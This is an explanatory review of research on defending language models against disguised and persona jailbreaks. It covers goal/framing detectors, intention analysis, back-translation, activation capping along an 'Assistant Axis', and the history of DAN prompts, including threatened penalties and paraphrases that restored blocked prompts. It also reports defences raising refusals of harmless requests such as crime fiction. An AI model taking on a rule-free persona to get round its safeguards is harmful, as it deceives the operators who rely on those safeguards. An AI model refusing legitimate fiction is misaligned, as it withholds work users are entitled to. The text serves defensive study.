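*Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives some indirect support to the idea that models understand the harmful goal of a disguised request but give it too little weight. On one set of disguised attacks, most of the models tested could name the harmful intention more than 90% of the time when asked, but without that step the models gave safe answers only about 30% of the time. However, the instruction to name the intention also told the models to consider safety, ethics and legality, so it may have prompted them to notice an intention they would otherwise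 have missed.

### Separating the goal from the framing

Farzam and colleagues used the distinction between goal and framing to build a detector called FrameShield. They started with GoalFrameBench, a collection of prompts in which the two vary separately. It draws on published jailbreaks generated by PAIR and harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. GPT-4.1 rewrote each prompt up to ten times with a new framing and the same goal, and up to ten times with a new goal and the same framing. The collection has 6,269 prompts, including the bare goals without any framing. These form 86,824 pairs that share a goal and 89,419 that share a framing.

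In the film example, the requests for the heroine's letter and for the essay on themes have the same goal. A request for a letter in which the heroine describes her new flat has the same framing as the first letter but a different goal.

The next component, ReDAct, is a small network that reads the activations at one layer of a language model. It produces two vectors, *v*<sub>g</sub> for the goal and *v*<sub>f</sub> for the framing, and the language model itself doesn't change. Training minimises a sum of three losses:

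$$\text{total loss} = L_{\text{pairs}} + a\,L_{\text{overlap}} + b\,L_{\text{rebuild}}$$

The constants *a* and *b* set how much the second and third losses count. The first loss, *L*<sub>pairs</sub>, is contrastive. It pulls the goal vectors of two prompts together if they share a goal and pushes them apart if they don't, and it treats the framing vectors in the same way. For a vector *v*, a partner *v*<sup>+</sup> and outsiders *v*<sub>j</sub><sup>−</sup>, it is

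$$-\log \frac{e^{\,v\cdot v^{+}/\tau}}{e^{\,v\cdot v^{+}/\tau} + \sum_j e^{\,v\cdot v_j^{-}/\tau}}$$

The constant τ controls how sensitive the loss is to differences in similarity. With one outsider, the loss is about 0.13 if the partner's scaled similarity is 2 points higher than the outsider's, and about 2.13 if it is 2 points lower. The second loss, *L*<sub>overlap</sub>, penalises overlap between the goal vector and the framing vector. The third, *L*<sub>rebuild</sub>, requires the two vectors together to reproduce the original activations, so that ReDAct can't separate them by discarding information.

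Farzam and colleagues deliberately allow some overlap, because not every goal makes sense in every framing. The remaining overlap is considerable. On Llama 3 8B, a prompt's framing explains 22% of the variation in the framing vector, and its goal explains 18%. The paper gives two sets of figures for Mistral 7B, and in one of them the goal explains slightly more of the variation in the framing vector than the framing does.

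FrameShield then compares each new framing vector with those of about 1,200 harmless prompts. It subtracts their mean and rescales the result so that harmless prompts vary equally in every direction. It ignores the main directions, which account for 80% of the original variation among harmless framings. The anomaly score is the squared length of what remains:

$$s(x) = \lVert z_f(x) - PP^{\top} z_f(x) \rVert^2$$

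Here *z*<sub>f</sub> is the rescaled framing vector, and *PP*<sup>⊤</sup> keeps only its main directions. FrameShield flags a prompt if its score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores for harmless framings.

Suppose three directions remain. A prompt with the values 1, 0 and −1 scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, while one with 3, 2 and 0 scores 9 + 4 + 0 = 13. If harmless framings follow a normal distribution, the cut-off is about 7.8, so the detector flags only the second prompt.

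FrameShield has two versions. One always reads the final layer. The other tests the layers in the second half of the model on 125 harmful and 125 harmless prompts, and reads the layer that best separates the two groups.

### How well FrameShield works

Farzam and colleagues compared both versions with JBShield, which checks a model's activations for directions associated with toxic content and with jailbreaks. The table shows the share of GoalFrameBench prompts that each detector classified correctly. The last column covers goal categories, such as fraud, that Farzam and colleagues left out when setting up the harmless reference.

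| Model | JBShield | FrameShield, final layer | FrameShield, selected layer | Selected layer, unseen categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2 0.5B | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
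| Qwen 3 4B | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

FrameShield's accuracy with a selected layer ranged from 0.74 to 0.94, compared with 0.59 to 0.75 for JBShield. FrameShield was more accurate on all eight models, though only by 0.01 on Llama 3 8B.

A separate comparison with Llama Guard and two other detectors looks more impressive but is hard to interpret. The accuracy and F1 scores of Llama Guard and GradSafe match what they would get on a test made up entirely of attacks, and FrameShield's do not, so the detectors probably faced different mixtures of prompts. (F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are attacks with the share of attacks that get flagged.)

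#### False alarms

An unusual framing isn't necessarily harmful. A poet's request for a villain's thoughts in the form of a shipping forecast may differ more from the reference set of harmless prompts than an attacker's worn-out film-script pretext does. The choice of reference set therefore determines which writers get flagged. If harmless users often use the same framing as attackers, the detector will learn to treat that framing as normal.

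By design, the 95th-percentile cut-off should also flag about one harmless prompt in twenty, but the actual rate seems to vary widely. We can estimate it from accuracy and F1 if we assume a ratio of attacks to harmless prompts, and the published scores fit a roughly equal split. On that assumption, the selected-layer version on Llama 3 8B flagged only about 1% of harmless prompts but caught little more than half of the attacks. On Vicuna 13B, it caught about 87% of attacks and flagged about a quarter of harmless prompts. The final-layer version on Llama 2 7B flagged roughly four harmless prompts in five, so its accuracy of 0.58 was hardly better than that of a detector that flags everything.

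#### What the detector has learned

Farzam and colleagues argue that FrameShield should generalise to unseen goals because it relies only on the framing. The last column of the table gives limited support for this. Accuracy fell on five of the eight models, for example from 0.94 to 0.65 on Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.81 to 0.59 on Vicuna 13B. The selected-layer version's average accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.74, little better than the final-layer version's 0.72 on the same categories.

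Farzam and colleagues made harmless prompts by having GPT-4.1 put a harmless goal into the framing of a jailbreak. If GPT-4.1 had preserved the framing exactly, a detector that relied only on framing could not have told the harmless prompts from the jailbreaks. FrameShield must therefore be using something else, either small changes that GPT-4.1 made during rewriting or goal information left in the framing vector. Farzam and colleagues say that some overlap between goal and framing information may help detection, which is plausible but weakens the argument that the detector doesn't depend on the goal.

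The tests covered new goals but not new kinds of framing. All the harmful framings came from PAIR's prompts or from GPT-4.1's imitations of them, so the test framings closely resemble the training ones. A more informative experiment would exclude every scholarly framing from training and then test on those. The tests also did not include attackers who know about the detector.

The labels also depend on the original goal, not on what a good answer to the framed request would contain. One goal labeled harmful is to write a post on how to bribe a university official. Its framed version asks for a letter in which someone explains a friend's situation and requests advice, and a complete answer need not explain bribery. One goal labeled harmless is to describe how well-known cults indoctrinated people, but its framed version asks for a chapter with step-by-step recruitment strategies, which is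 closer to a manual.

### Asking for the intention first

Another approach is to recover the plain request and judge it without its framing. Zhang and colleagues (not the team that studied image attacks) do this with intention analysis, which needs no training. The model first states the essential intention of the user's message. It then answers the message, given that statement and an instruction to follow its safety policy.

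Intention analysis reduced the average success rate of five kinds of attack on Vicuna 7B from 79% to 3%. On MPT 30B, another open model, it reduced the average for four kinds from 70% to 8%. For most of the attacks, the researchers counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The method also made some models less helpful on ordinary requests. Llama 3 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 78.8% to 69.6%, and DeepSeek 67B's from 86.4% to 78.6%, though Vicuna 13B's rose slightly.

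It is less clear that the method works by recovering the request. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intentions with a placeholder or random tokens, the success rate of a set of role-play jailbreaks rose but stayed below 10%, far lower than without the defence. The policy reminder and the extra text after the attack probably account for much of the protection. Stating the goal correctly also doesn't guarantee a safe answer, since MPT 30B identified nearly every intention but still gave harmful answers in up to 19% of cases.

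Intention analysis did less well in later tests. Yeo and colleagues compared it with their own method, Intent-FT, which trains a model to write out the intention behind a request before answering. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Attack | No defence | Intention analysis | Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | DeepInception | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 88 | 32 | 19 |
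| Qwen 2.5 7B | DeepInception | 63 | 0 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | PAIR | 99 | 89 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | DeepInception | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | PAIR | 98 | 60 | 40 |

Intention analysis completely stopped DeepInception, which uses a fixed fictional template. But PAIR, which can keep revising its framing, still succeeded 32% to 89% of the time. Yeo and colleagues found that the stated intentions often missed the hidden harm.

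A larger model wrote the training examples for Intent-FT. It received 100 disguised requests with their plain versions, so it had the right answer when it explained each intention. The training set also included five times as many harmless requests. The explanations never labelled a request harmful or safe, because a wrong label could have led the trained model to refuse a harmless one. Intent-FT was much better against PAIR, but the attack still succeeded 40% of the time on GPT-4.1 mini, a rate far too high for a service to rely on Intent-FT alone.

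*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026, not the Chen and colleagues who developed SafeEnd) reports that PAIR succeeded 5% of the time against two-step intention analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 32% in the earlier test. The two tests used different harmful requests and judges, and possibly different amounts of effort by the attacker, so the lower rate doesn't show that the method has improved. PAIR's success rate rose to about 20% when a single response contained both the intention and the answer.

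Chen and colleagues also found that in one case the model stated the intention in the first step and then immediately wrote the forbidden text, though it refused in the second step. A service could prevent this leak by hiding the first response, but the example suggests that an attack can also disrupt the analysis, because the model has to read the attack to analyse it.

#### A separate analyser

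A service can use a second model to analyse requests without ever answering the user. The system in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) includes such an analyser, which reads the whole conversation and explains its verdict. It runs several times, and if neither verdict leads by at least two votes, it reassesses the request along with the competing explanations. Its instructions include a warning that harmless requests may also contain patterns typical of jailbreaks. This warning is appropriate for a novelist's requests, but the analyser may not follow it.

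Yin and colleagues tested a similar method, SelfDefend-Intent, on Qwen 2.5 72B. It reduced the success rate of saved PAIR prompts from 45% to 16%, but 5% of ordinary AlpacaEval requests were refused. One branch of their own detector, DoubtProbe, extracts the parts of a prompt, rebuilds the prompt from them and checks whether anything was lost. On its own, this branch still let 34% of the PAIR prompts succeed. Fluent framings can pass this check because they lose nothing in the rebuilding. The request for the heroine's letter, for example, keeps its writer, recipient and date. A second branch, which directly assesses what the prompt means, reduced the rate to 5% on its own.

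### Working back from the answer

Back-translation, introduced in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024), infers the request from the model's answer instead of the attacker's text. The target model first answers the prompt, but the user doesn't see the answer yet. A second model reads only that answer and guesses the request behind it. The target model then responds to the guessed request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

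If the streaming assistant writes a letter that describes the hero's death in the last scene, the second model might guess that someone asked how the film ends. The assistant would refuse that question, so the letter would be blocked. But the second model might instead guess that someone asked for a letter about a bereavement, which the assistant would write, so the letter would reach the customer. The service would have to include its rule on endings in the second model's instructions, because the letter alone doesn't show that it breaks the rule.

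Wang and colleagues tested back-translation on 50 harmful requests. When PAIR generated its prompts without access to the defence, back-translation reduced PAIR's success rate from 64% to 12% on GPT-3.5, from 36% to 2% on Llama 2 13B and from 92% to 6% on Vicuna 13B. When PAIR attacked the defended models directly, it succeeded 24%, 6% and 44% of the time, respectively. In the same test on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 96% of the time against a paraphrasing defence.

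The second model sometimes guesses a request that doesn't match the answer, which could lead to needless refusals. Wang and colleagues therefore check how probable the first *N* tokens of the answer *O* are, given the guessed request *S*′:

$$l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(O_i \mid S', O_{1 \ldots i-1})$$

If *l* is below −2, the method discards the guess and releases the answer. This raised Vicuna's average score for ordinary answers from 6.11 to 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.80 without any defence. The check could be weak against fiction, because a plain request for the ending doesn't make the opening of a letter to a sister very probable. A guess that strips away more of the framing is therefore more likely to be discarded. Wang and colleagues did not report how often this happened.

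Later work has scrutinized back-translation less than intention analysis. Its published results are for models from 2023, and Yeo et al., Yin et al. and Chen et al. did not include it in their comparisons.

#### Matching the prompt to the answer

Chen and colleagues propose SENTINEL, a defence that examines the answer while the model is still writing it. It looks for short stretches of the prompt and the answer that have similar activations, on the assumption that the real goal appears in both. It keeps the matching parts, drops most of the rest and measures how strongly the remaining text activates a direction associated with refusal. SENTINEL stops generation if this score is too high.

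On four small open models, SENTINEL reduced PAIR's success rate from between 18% and 67% to between 2% and 7%. An attacker with full access to Vicuna 7B who tried to disrupt the matching had success rates of at most 7%. With the published settings, SENTINEL checks the answer every 10 tokens, but only ten times. The first 100 tokens of a short story can easily be scenery, so a service that allows fiction would need to keep checking.

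The models also refused more harmless requests that sound dangerous. On OR-Bench questions of this kind, Mistral 7B's refusal rate rose from 2% to 25%, and Llama 3 8B's from 7% to 30%. Refusals of ordinary requests stayed at about 3% or lower, but a crime novelist's questions are much more like the OR-Bench ones.

### Legitimate fiction

A detector that judges only the plain request can also misjudge a novelist, because the framing sometimes makes a request harmless. If a novelist asks for a chapter in which a clumsy thief fails to rob a bank, removing the story leaves a request about bank robbery. The assistant should refuse to plan a robbery, but it has no reason to refuse the chapter. A method that removes the framing works only if it keeps track of how the framing changed what was being asked for.

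The answer is more useful evidence here. If the chapter contains only panic and a jammed door, the second model in back-translation should infer a request for a comic crime story, and the system can return the chapter. If it contains a working plan, the second model should infer a request for that plan. In practice, Wang and colleagues instruct the second model to choose the most harmful request that could explain the answer. This helps catch disguised attacks, but it also makes the clumsy thief's story more likely to be mistaken for one.

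The published tests don't show how often defended assistants refuse harmless fiction requests, because their helpfulness and over-refusal figures don't report fiction separately. GoalFrameBench includes harmless prompts written as if by novelists and scriptwriters, but Farzam and colleagues used them to test detectors and didn't check whether a defended assistant would still write the story.

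## Dual-persona attacks and how they are detected

When a dual-persona attack works, the streaming assistant declines to reveal an ending, then reveals it in the voice of the film buff who supposedly has no rules.

ChatGPT produced a harmless example in December 2022, when a user asked it for the date and time, which it had no way of knowing. According to Slashdot, it split its reply, explaining as itself that it couldn't give the date and answering as a character called DAN with a date and a time to the minute. DAN's answer was a guess, because a second persona can remove a refusal but gives the model no new knowledge.

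Most role-play changes the manner of the assistant's answers and leaves its rules alone. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, gives the example of a user who has ChatGPT answer elegantly as a British nobleman. An attack can also use a persona without being a dual-persona attack. If the film buff replaces the assistant, there is one unrestricted voice and no refusal. In a fictional framing, the forbidden content sits inside a story, like the heroine's letter to her sister, whereas the film buff speaks directly to the customer.

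Single-persona and dual-persona attacks overlap in practice. Some of the prompts known as DAN ask the model to answer in one voice and others in two, and researchers usually study both as persona jailbreaks.

### Why a refusal stops being evidence of safety

When a model answers in one voice, a refusal at the start usually means nothing forbidden follows. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) describes how early jailbreak studies relied on this, counting an attack as successful if the response did not begin with a stock refusal phrase.

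A two-voice answer defeats that check. The streaming assistant's response begins with an apology, so the check records a failed attack, even though the response reveals the ending three lines later. A researcher who relied on this check would underestimate the attack success rate, and a service that used it as a live filter would send the spoiler to the customer.

Asking for a refusing voice alongside the unrestricted one may also make the model more likely to comply. Safety training and the user's instructions are competing objectives, and a prompt that asks for two answers lets the model satisfy the first with a refusal and the second with a compliant answer. Testing this would require comparing how often the model complies as the same unrestricted character with and without the refusing voice.

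### The history of "Do Anything Now"

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", began as a Reddit post in December 2022. A student called Walker wrote it after seeing other users make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) reports that Walker spent about an hour and a half testing the prompt and wanted a neutral character, not an evil one. He and the people who wrote later versions complained that ChatGPT's restrictions were too broad, though they generally agreed that it needed some.

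Within days, some users found that the prompt no longer worked. They suspected that OpenAI had intervened, but the company declined to comment to The Washington Post. The newspaper's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) describes how users changed the wording until the prompt worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. DAN 5.0, which went viral in February 2023, added an invented penalty for stepping out of character.

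Users had no power to carry out the threatened penalty. According to the newspaper, the threat worked because ChatGPT produces plausible continuations, and a plausible response to a threat is to act afraid and comply.

#### A year of collected prompts

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) carried out the first systematic study of jailbreaks shared online. They gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and open datasets. They identified 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mainly from users' tags. To check this, three people labelled a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly.

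Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 accounts kept refining theirs for more than 100 days. The average jailbreak had 555 tokens, about one and a half times as many as an ordinary prompt.

Shen and colleagues measured how many single-character edits would turn one prompt into another, linked similar prompts and looked for clusters. They found 131 clusters, which they call communities, and 11 of these had at least nine prompts. The "Basic" community contains the original DAN and its close variants. The "Opposite" community is the clearest case of a dual-persona attack, with one role that answers normally and another that always contradicts it. Prompts in other communities used different devices, such as claiming that the conversation was exempt from the usual rules, so the study's averages also cover prompts that are not dual-persona attacks.

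The researchers combined five prompts from each of the 11 communities with 390 questions from 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. They repeated each combination five times, which gave 107,250 test samples, and ran these on six models. On GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, compared with 41.0% for the same questions without a jailbreak.

The baseline is high because the models readily answered requests in some of the restricted areas. On political lobbying, GPT-3.5 complied 96.7% of the time when asked plainly and 89.6% with a jailbreak. On illegal activity, the rate rose from 5.3% to 51.7%, which better shows how these prompts affect a rule that a model normally follows.

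Shen and colleagues repeated the test on later versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0 | 68.5 | 99.8 |
| June 2023 | 41.3 | 67.1 | 99.7 |
| November 2023 | 41.6 | 10.3 | 47.7 |

The November version answered plain questions as often as before, so it had not become stricter in general. But it refused even to add one and one when the sum came with a jailbreak that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspect an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the prompts themselves. Automatic paraphrases and random typos brought the average success rate back up to between 27% and 39%, so the safeguard, if it exists, depended partly on the prompts' wording, as lexical matching does.

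#### Persona prompts on newer models

*Blind Compliance* (2026) says that DAN had a success rate of at least 95% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that later efforts to protect models from persona jailbreaks had "minimal success". Both statements seem too strong. The 95% appears to come from Shen and colleagues, who reported it for five highly effective prompts out of 55, not for DAN in general. Their November 2023 results also show that a developer can make the prompts in circulation much less effective, even if rewording them restores some of the effect.

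*LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT and Gemini models against a set of attacks that included DAN, using 630 questions about 76 types of crime. GPT-3.5 was the most vulnerable GPT model, and the newer o1 and o3-mini were the most robust. However, attacks that keep revising their prompts, such as PAIR, still scored close to the maximum of 5 for harmfulness on both newer models. Developers can defend against a fixed prompt that has been public for years, such as DAN, much more easily than against an attacker who can try another persona.

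Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also observe in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that stronger safeguards push attackers towards more complex jailbreaks. Based on this trend, a plain copy of DAN would probably fail on the leading models of late 2026, but neither study tested those models.

### The assistant as a character

Walker told the Post that he wanted ChatGPT to be its "real self". *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that it has no real self, and that the polite assistant is also a character, which a jailbreak replaces with another.

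A developer can turn a language model into a chat partner by putting a short description of a helpful assistant before the conversation, often with some sample dialogue. The model continues the text, and the most plausible continuation is whatever such an assistant would say next. But the description is brief, and the conversation soon adds to it or overrides it. If a user's message describes a reckless film buff, the most plausible next line may be one that suits that character. The model can draw on many examples, because its training text includes novels, screenplays and interviews full of characters who break rules.

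Shanahan and colleagues refine this picture by pointing out that an actor usually settles on one part, while a model keeps many possible characters open. They compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object. If the user asks for the answer and then regenerates the response, the model may name a different object that fits all its earlier replies, because it had never chosen one. Similarly, a conversation narrows the range of characters that could be speaking without necessarily reducing it to one.

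This account fits a two-voice answer well. Each speaker in a script has to stay in character, so a refusal from the assistant and a spoiler from the film buff are both good continuations. The account also resembles the explanation that the examples in a many-shot attack are evidence about the speaker, except that here the prompt specifies the new character instead of leaving the model to infer it from examples. Role confusion is a different problem, in which a model mistakes who wrote a passage.

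Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about base models, before safety training, and they say it is unclear how well the account applies after that training. They also don't claim that a model contains explicit representations of characters. The account is useful for describing behaviour, but it doesn't show developers where to look for the displaced assistant or how to prevent the displacement.

### The Assistant Axis

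In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined the activations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each with another model's help. Each target model answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model removed the responses that didn't express the role.

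Averaging the activations over the remaining responses gave one vector per role. The researchers made another average, *h*<sub>A</sub>, from responses in which the model behaved as its normal self. The Assistant Axis is the difference between that vector and the mean of the *R* role vectors *h*<sub>r</sub>:

$$v = h_A - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} h_r$$

The dot product of the activations with *v* gives the response's position on the axis. A high value means the model is close to its usual assistant behaviour.

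This direction closely matched the main way in which the role vectors differed, which gave Lu and colleagues reason to think it matters. Reviewers and consultants were near one end, and bards and ghosts near the other. The order of the roles was also very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92.

#### What moves a model along the axis

In one study, 1,100 prompts each combined a system prompt that assigns a harmful persona with a question for that persona to answer. These prompts succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Adding a vector that pushed the model's activations towards the assistant persona made harmful answers much less common. The models usually engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. Pushing the activations away from the assistant persona made harmful answers slightly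 more common.

In one conversation, a user's first message told Qwen to act as a broker of insider-trading information. Qwen's responses started far from the assistant end and moved further away when the user asked about the broker's background. Requests for practical explanations gradually brought them back. Qwen had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions, but at that point it refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

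Models could also drift away from the assistant end without an attack. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the assistant end in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI.

The drift in long conversations seems to come mainly from what the user is asking by that point, not from length alone. The content of the latest user message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in a response's position, but hardly any of the change from the previous response.

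#### Limiting the movement

Activation capping prevents the activations from moving too far from the assistant end. With *v* scaled to length 1, the method updates the activations *h* by

$$h \leftarrow h - v\,\min(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

where ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position on the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 3 and a token's activations are at 5, nothing happens. If they are at 1, the formula adds 2*v* and moves them up to 3.

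Lu and colleagues set τ near the position of a typical assistant response and applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The cap reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

This is a good result for a method that needs no retraining, but a 60% cut still lets many attacks through. Prompts that worked 80% of the time would still work 32% of the time. The researchers chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these same jailbreaks and tests, so the benefit might be smaller on new ones.

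The jailbreaks assigned a single persona, so it is unclear how the cap would handle two. Because it acts on every token, it could in principle restrain the film buff without changing the assistant's refusal. A monitor that averages over the whole response would have more trouble detecting the attack. If the refusal scores 10 on the axis and an equally long answer from the film buff scores 2, the average is 6, which might look normal.

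### Is the axis really a persona?

Despite its name, the Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its normal behaviour and gives little information about what the model has become instead. In one test, Lu and colleagues had a model play a role in its first response and then asked it an unrelated harmful question. The correlation between the first response's position on the axis and the rate of harmful answers to that question was only 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounted for about 15% to 27% of the variation. When the model played angels and demons, both roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

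This direction may also measure style. Roles far from the assistant tend to speak theatrically, and steering models strongly away from the assistant made them write mystical, poetic prose. Practical explanations kept models near the assistant end. A direction that separated dry prose from dramatic prose would show much of the same pattern, and research on role confusion has found that style can act like an official role marker inside a model.

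The axis affects what the model claims to be as well as how it writes. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and asked for its name while it played a "debugger", it stopped identifying itself as a language model and claimed to be a software developer with a human name and over a decade of experience.

The same direction also made text from base models more likely to describe helpful people such as therapists and consultants. This supports Shanahan and colleagues' view that the assistant draws on characters from the training text. It also means the direction isn't specific to the assistant that safety training produces.

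Lu and colleagues acknowledge that treating the assistant as a single linear direction is "likely flawed", since some of its traits may be represented in a more complicated way or exist only in the model's parameters. None of their three models was a frontier model, and none used reasoning. For defence, the axis is best treated as a useful control on the model's behaviour, whether or not it represents a persona.

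### Detecting persona prompts from their traces

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) train a classifier to recognise how jailbreaks in general affect each layer of a model, without looking for a persona. Like FrameShield, the classifier uses activations instead of words, but it does not separate a prompt's goal from its framing.

For each layer, they arrange the activations in a three-dimensional array with one axis for prompts, one for token positions and one for the individual numbers. They then approximate the array as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

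$$X_{ntj} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\, b_{tr}\, c_{jr}$$

Here *a*<sub>nr</sub> is the strength of pattern *r* in prompt *n*, while *b* and *c* describe where the pattern appears among the tokens and activations. Each prompt has 20 strengths per layer, which a small classifier uses to estimate the probability that the prompt is a jailbreak. Across eight models, the classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well, even in early layers.

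The defence applies this to each new prompt. While generating the response, the model skips any layer whose estimated probability is above 0.7, because a layer with a strong trace of the jailbreak may also help carry it out. Kadali and Papalexakis note that the trace alone doesn't prove this.

They tested the defence on a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose ability to refuse had been removed, so that any protection would come from skipping layers. The test used 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts.

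| What the defence skipped | Jailbreaks blocked | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless prompts disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer outputs | 78 | 22 | 6 |
| Attention components only | 61 | 39 | 8 |

The term "blocked" is generous because it includes truncated, repetitive and incoherent responses. These prevent harm, but a customer would see a broken product instead of a refusal. The results also don't include a success rate for the same jailbreaks with no layers skipped, so the improvement could be smaller than 78 points.

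The test prompts and the training set's jailbreaks both came from Shen and colleagues' collection. Kadali and Papalexakis kept the two sets separate, but the collection contains many close variants of the same text, so a test with newly written characters would be harder.

#### Why most of the failures were persona prompts

Most of the 22 jailbreaks that still worked relied on a persona or role-play. Kadali and Papalexakis explain that these prompts are meant to establish lasting control over the model's identity, tone and format, sometimes by requiring a label before each of the character's lines. The prompts repeat these instructions throughout, so some of the instructions can still take effect after the model skips the layers that the jailbreak affects most.

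This explanation is plausible because the remaining layers can still use many copies of the instruction, and once the model has written the character's label, its own output becomes another cue to continue in that voice. But the researchers didn't test the explanation, for example by removing the repetitions and running the prompts again.

Persona prompts may also dominate the failures simply because they were common in the test set, even if they were no harder to block than the rest. If 80 of the 100 jailbreaks used a persona, we would expect about 18 of the 22 failures to use one by chance. The paper doesn't report how many of the 78 blocked prompts used a persona, so the result can't show that personas are especially hard to block.

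Some other failures came from attacks that spread their influence over many layers without pushing any of them above 0.7. To be cautious, the researchers also counted as failures a few responses that kept the jailbreak's framing but contained nothing explicitly harmful.

### Judging each voice separately

An output check can avoid being thrown off by a misleading refusal by splitting the response into its voices and checking each one separately. The streaming service would block the response if any part revealed the ending, even if another part contained a refusal.

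The closest published evidence is Mu's comparison of six automated judges of jailbreak success. The most accurate, JADES, breaks the harmful question into smaller questions, finds the sentences in the response relevant to each one and scores them separately. It agreed with human labels on 92.3% of 400 responses in one dataset and 95.2% of 330 in another, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. A refusal elsewhere in the response should have little effect on such a score. StrongReject, which came second, first checks whether the response is a refusal and gives it zero if so. It could wrongly give zero to a two-voice answer if the judge gave too much weight to the apology.

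Mu did not report results for two-voice answers, and JADES divides responses by question, not by speaker. Examining parts of a response isn't enough by itself. JailMeter also extracts the relevant passages before judging them, but it ranked below JADES, StrongReject and HarmBench on the second dataset, which JailMeter's own developers created.

A researcher can give JADES the plain harmful question, but a live service sees only the disguised prompt. The streaming service can still check whether each passage reveals an ending, because it knows its own rule. It doesn't need to work out who is speaking, which helps when the voices have no labels or interrupt each other.

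More parts mean more chances of a false alarm. If a check wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless response of *m* passages is

$$1 - 0.99^{m}$$

which is nearly 10% for ten passages. The service would also need to check the response as a whole, since two characters could each give half of the ending.

A check can also react to the character's tone instead of the content of its answer. Shen and colleagues tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for categories such as hate and violence in responses. It reduced the success rate of the most effective jailbreak by 43 percentage points, but that of the average jailbreak by only 9. For the most effective one, the reduction was 83 points on health questions and only 19 on malware. Since health advice isn't one of the categories the paper mentions, the tool was probably responding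 to the character's abusive language and would not flag the same advice from a polite character.

#### A second voice as the checker

*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a second persona as a defense, training an "honest persona" into the model to review what the main persona has written. The researchers tested it on Qwen 3 32B and Gemma 3 27B against DAN and a newer jailbreak. They counted an attack as successful only if the main model produced harmful content and the reviewer approved it.

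The reviewer never failed in 30 attempts aimed only at the main model, but with so few attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%. An automated tool that attacked the reviewer directly succeeded after four attempts on average, though a simple addition to the reviewer's instructions was enough to protect it in Qwen. An attack can also work on a reviewer that reads it, so a service would do better to show a separate checker only the response and the rule.

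### The cost to role-play and companion products

Suppose a customer asks the streaming assistant for a spoiler-free debate between two critics, one who loves a film and one who hates it. Like a prompt from the "Opposite" community, the request has two voices, one of which disagrees with everything the other says. A detector that flagged this structure alone would block a legitimate use of the product.

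Shen and colleagues found the same problem when they mapped prompts by meaning. Most jailbreaks lay close to ordinary prompts for games and stories in which ChatGPT plays a character. They warn that this makes jailbreaks hard to detect from meaning alone.

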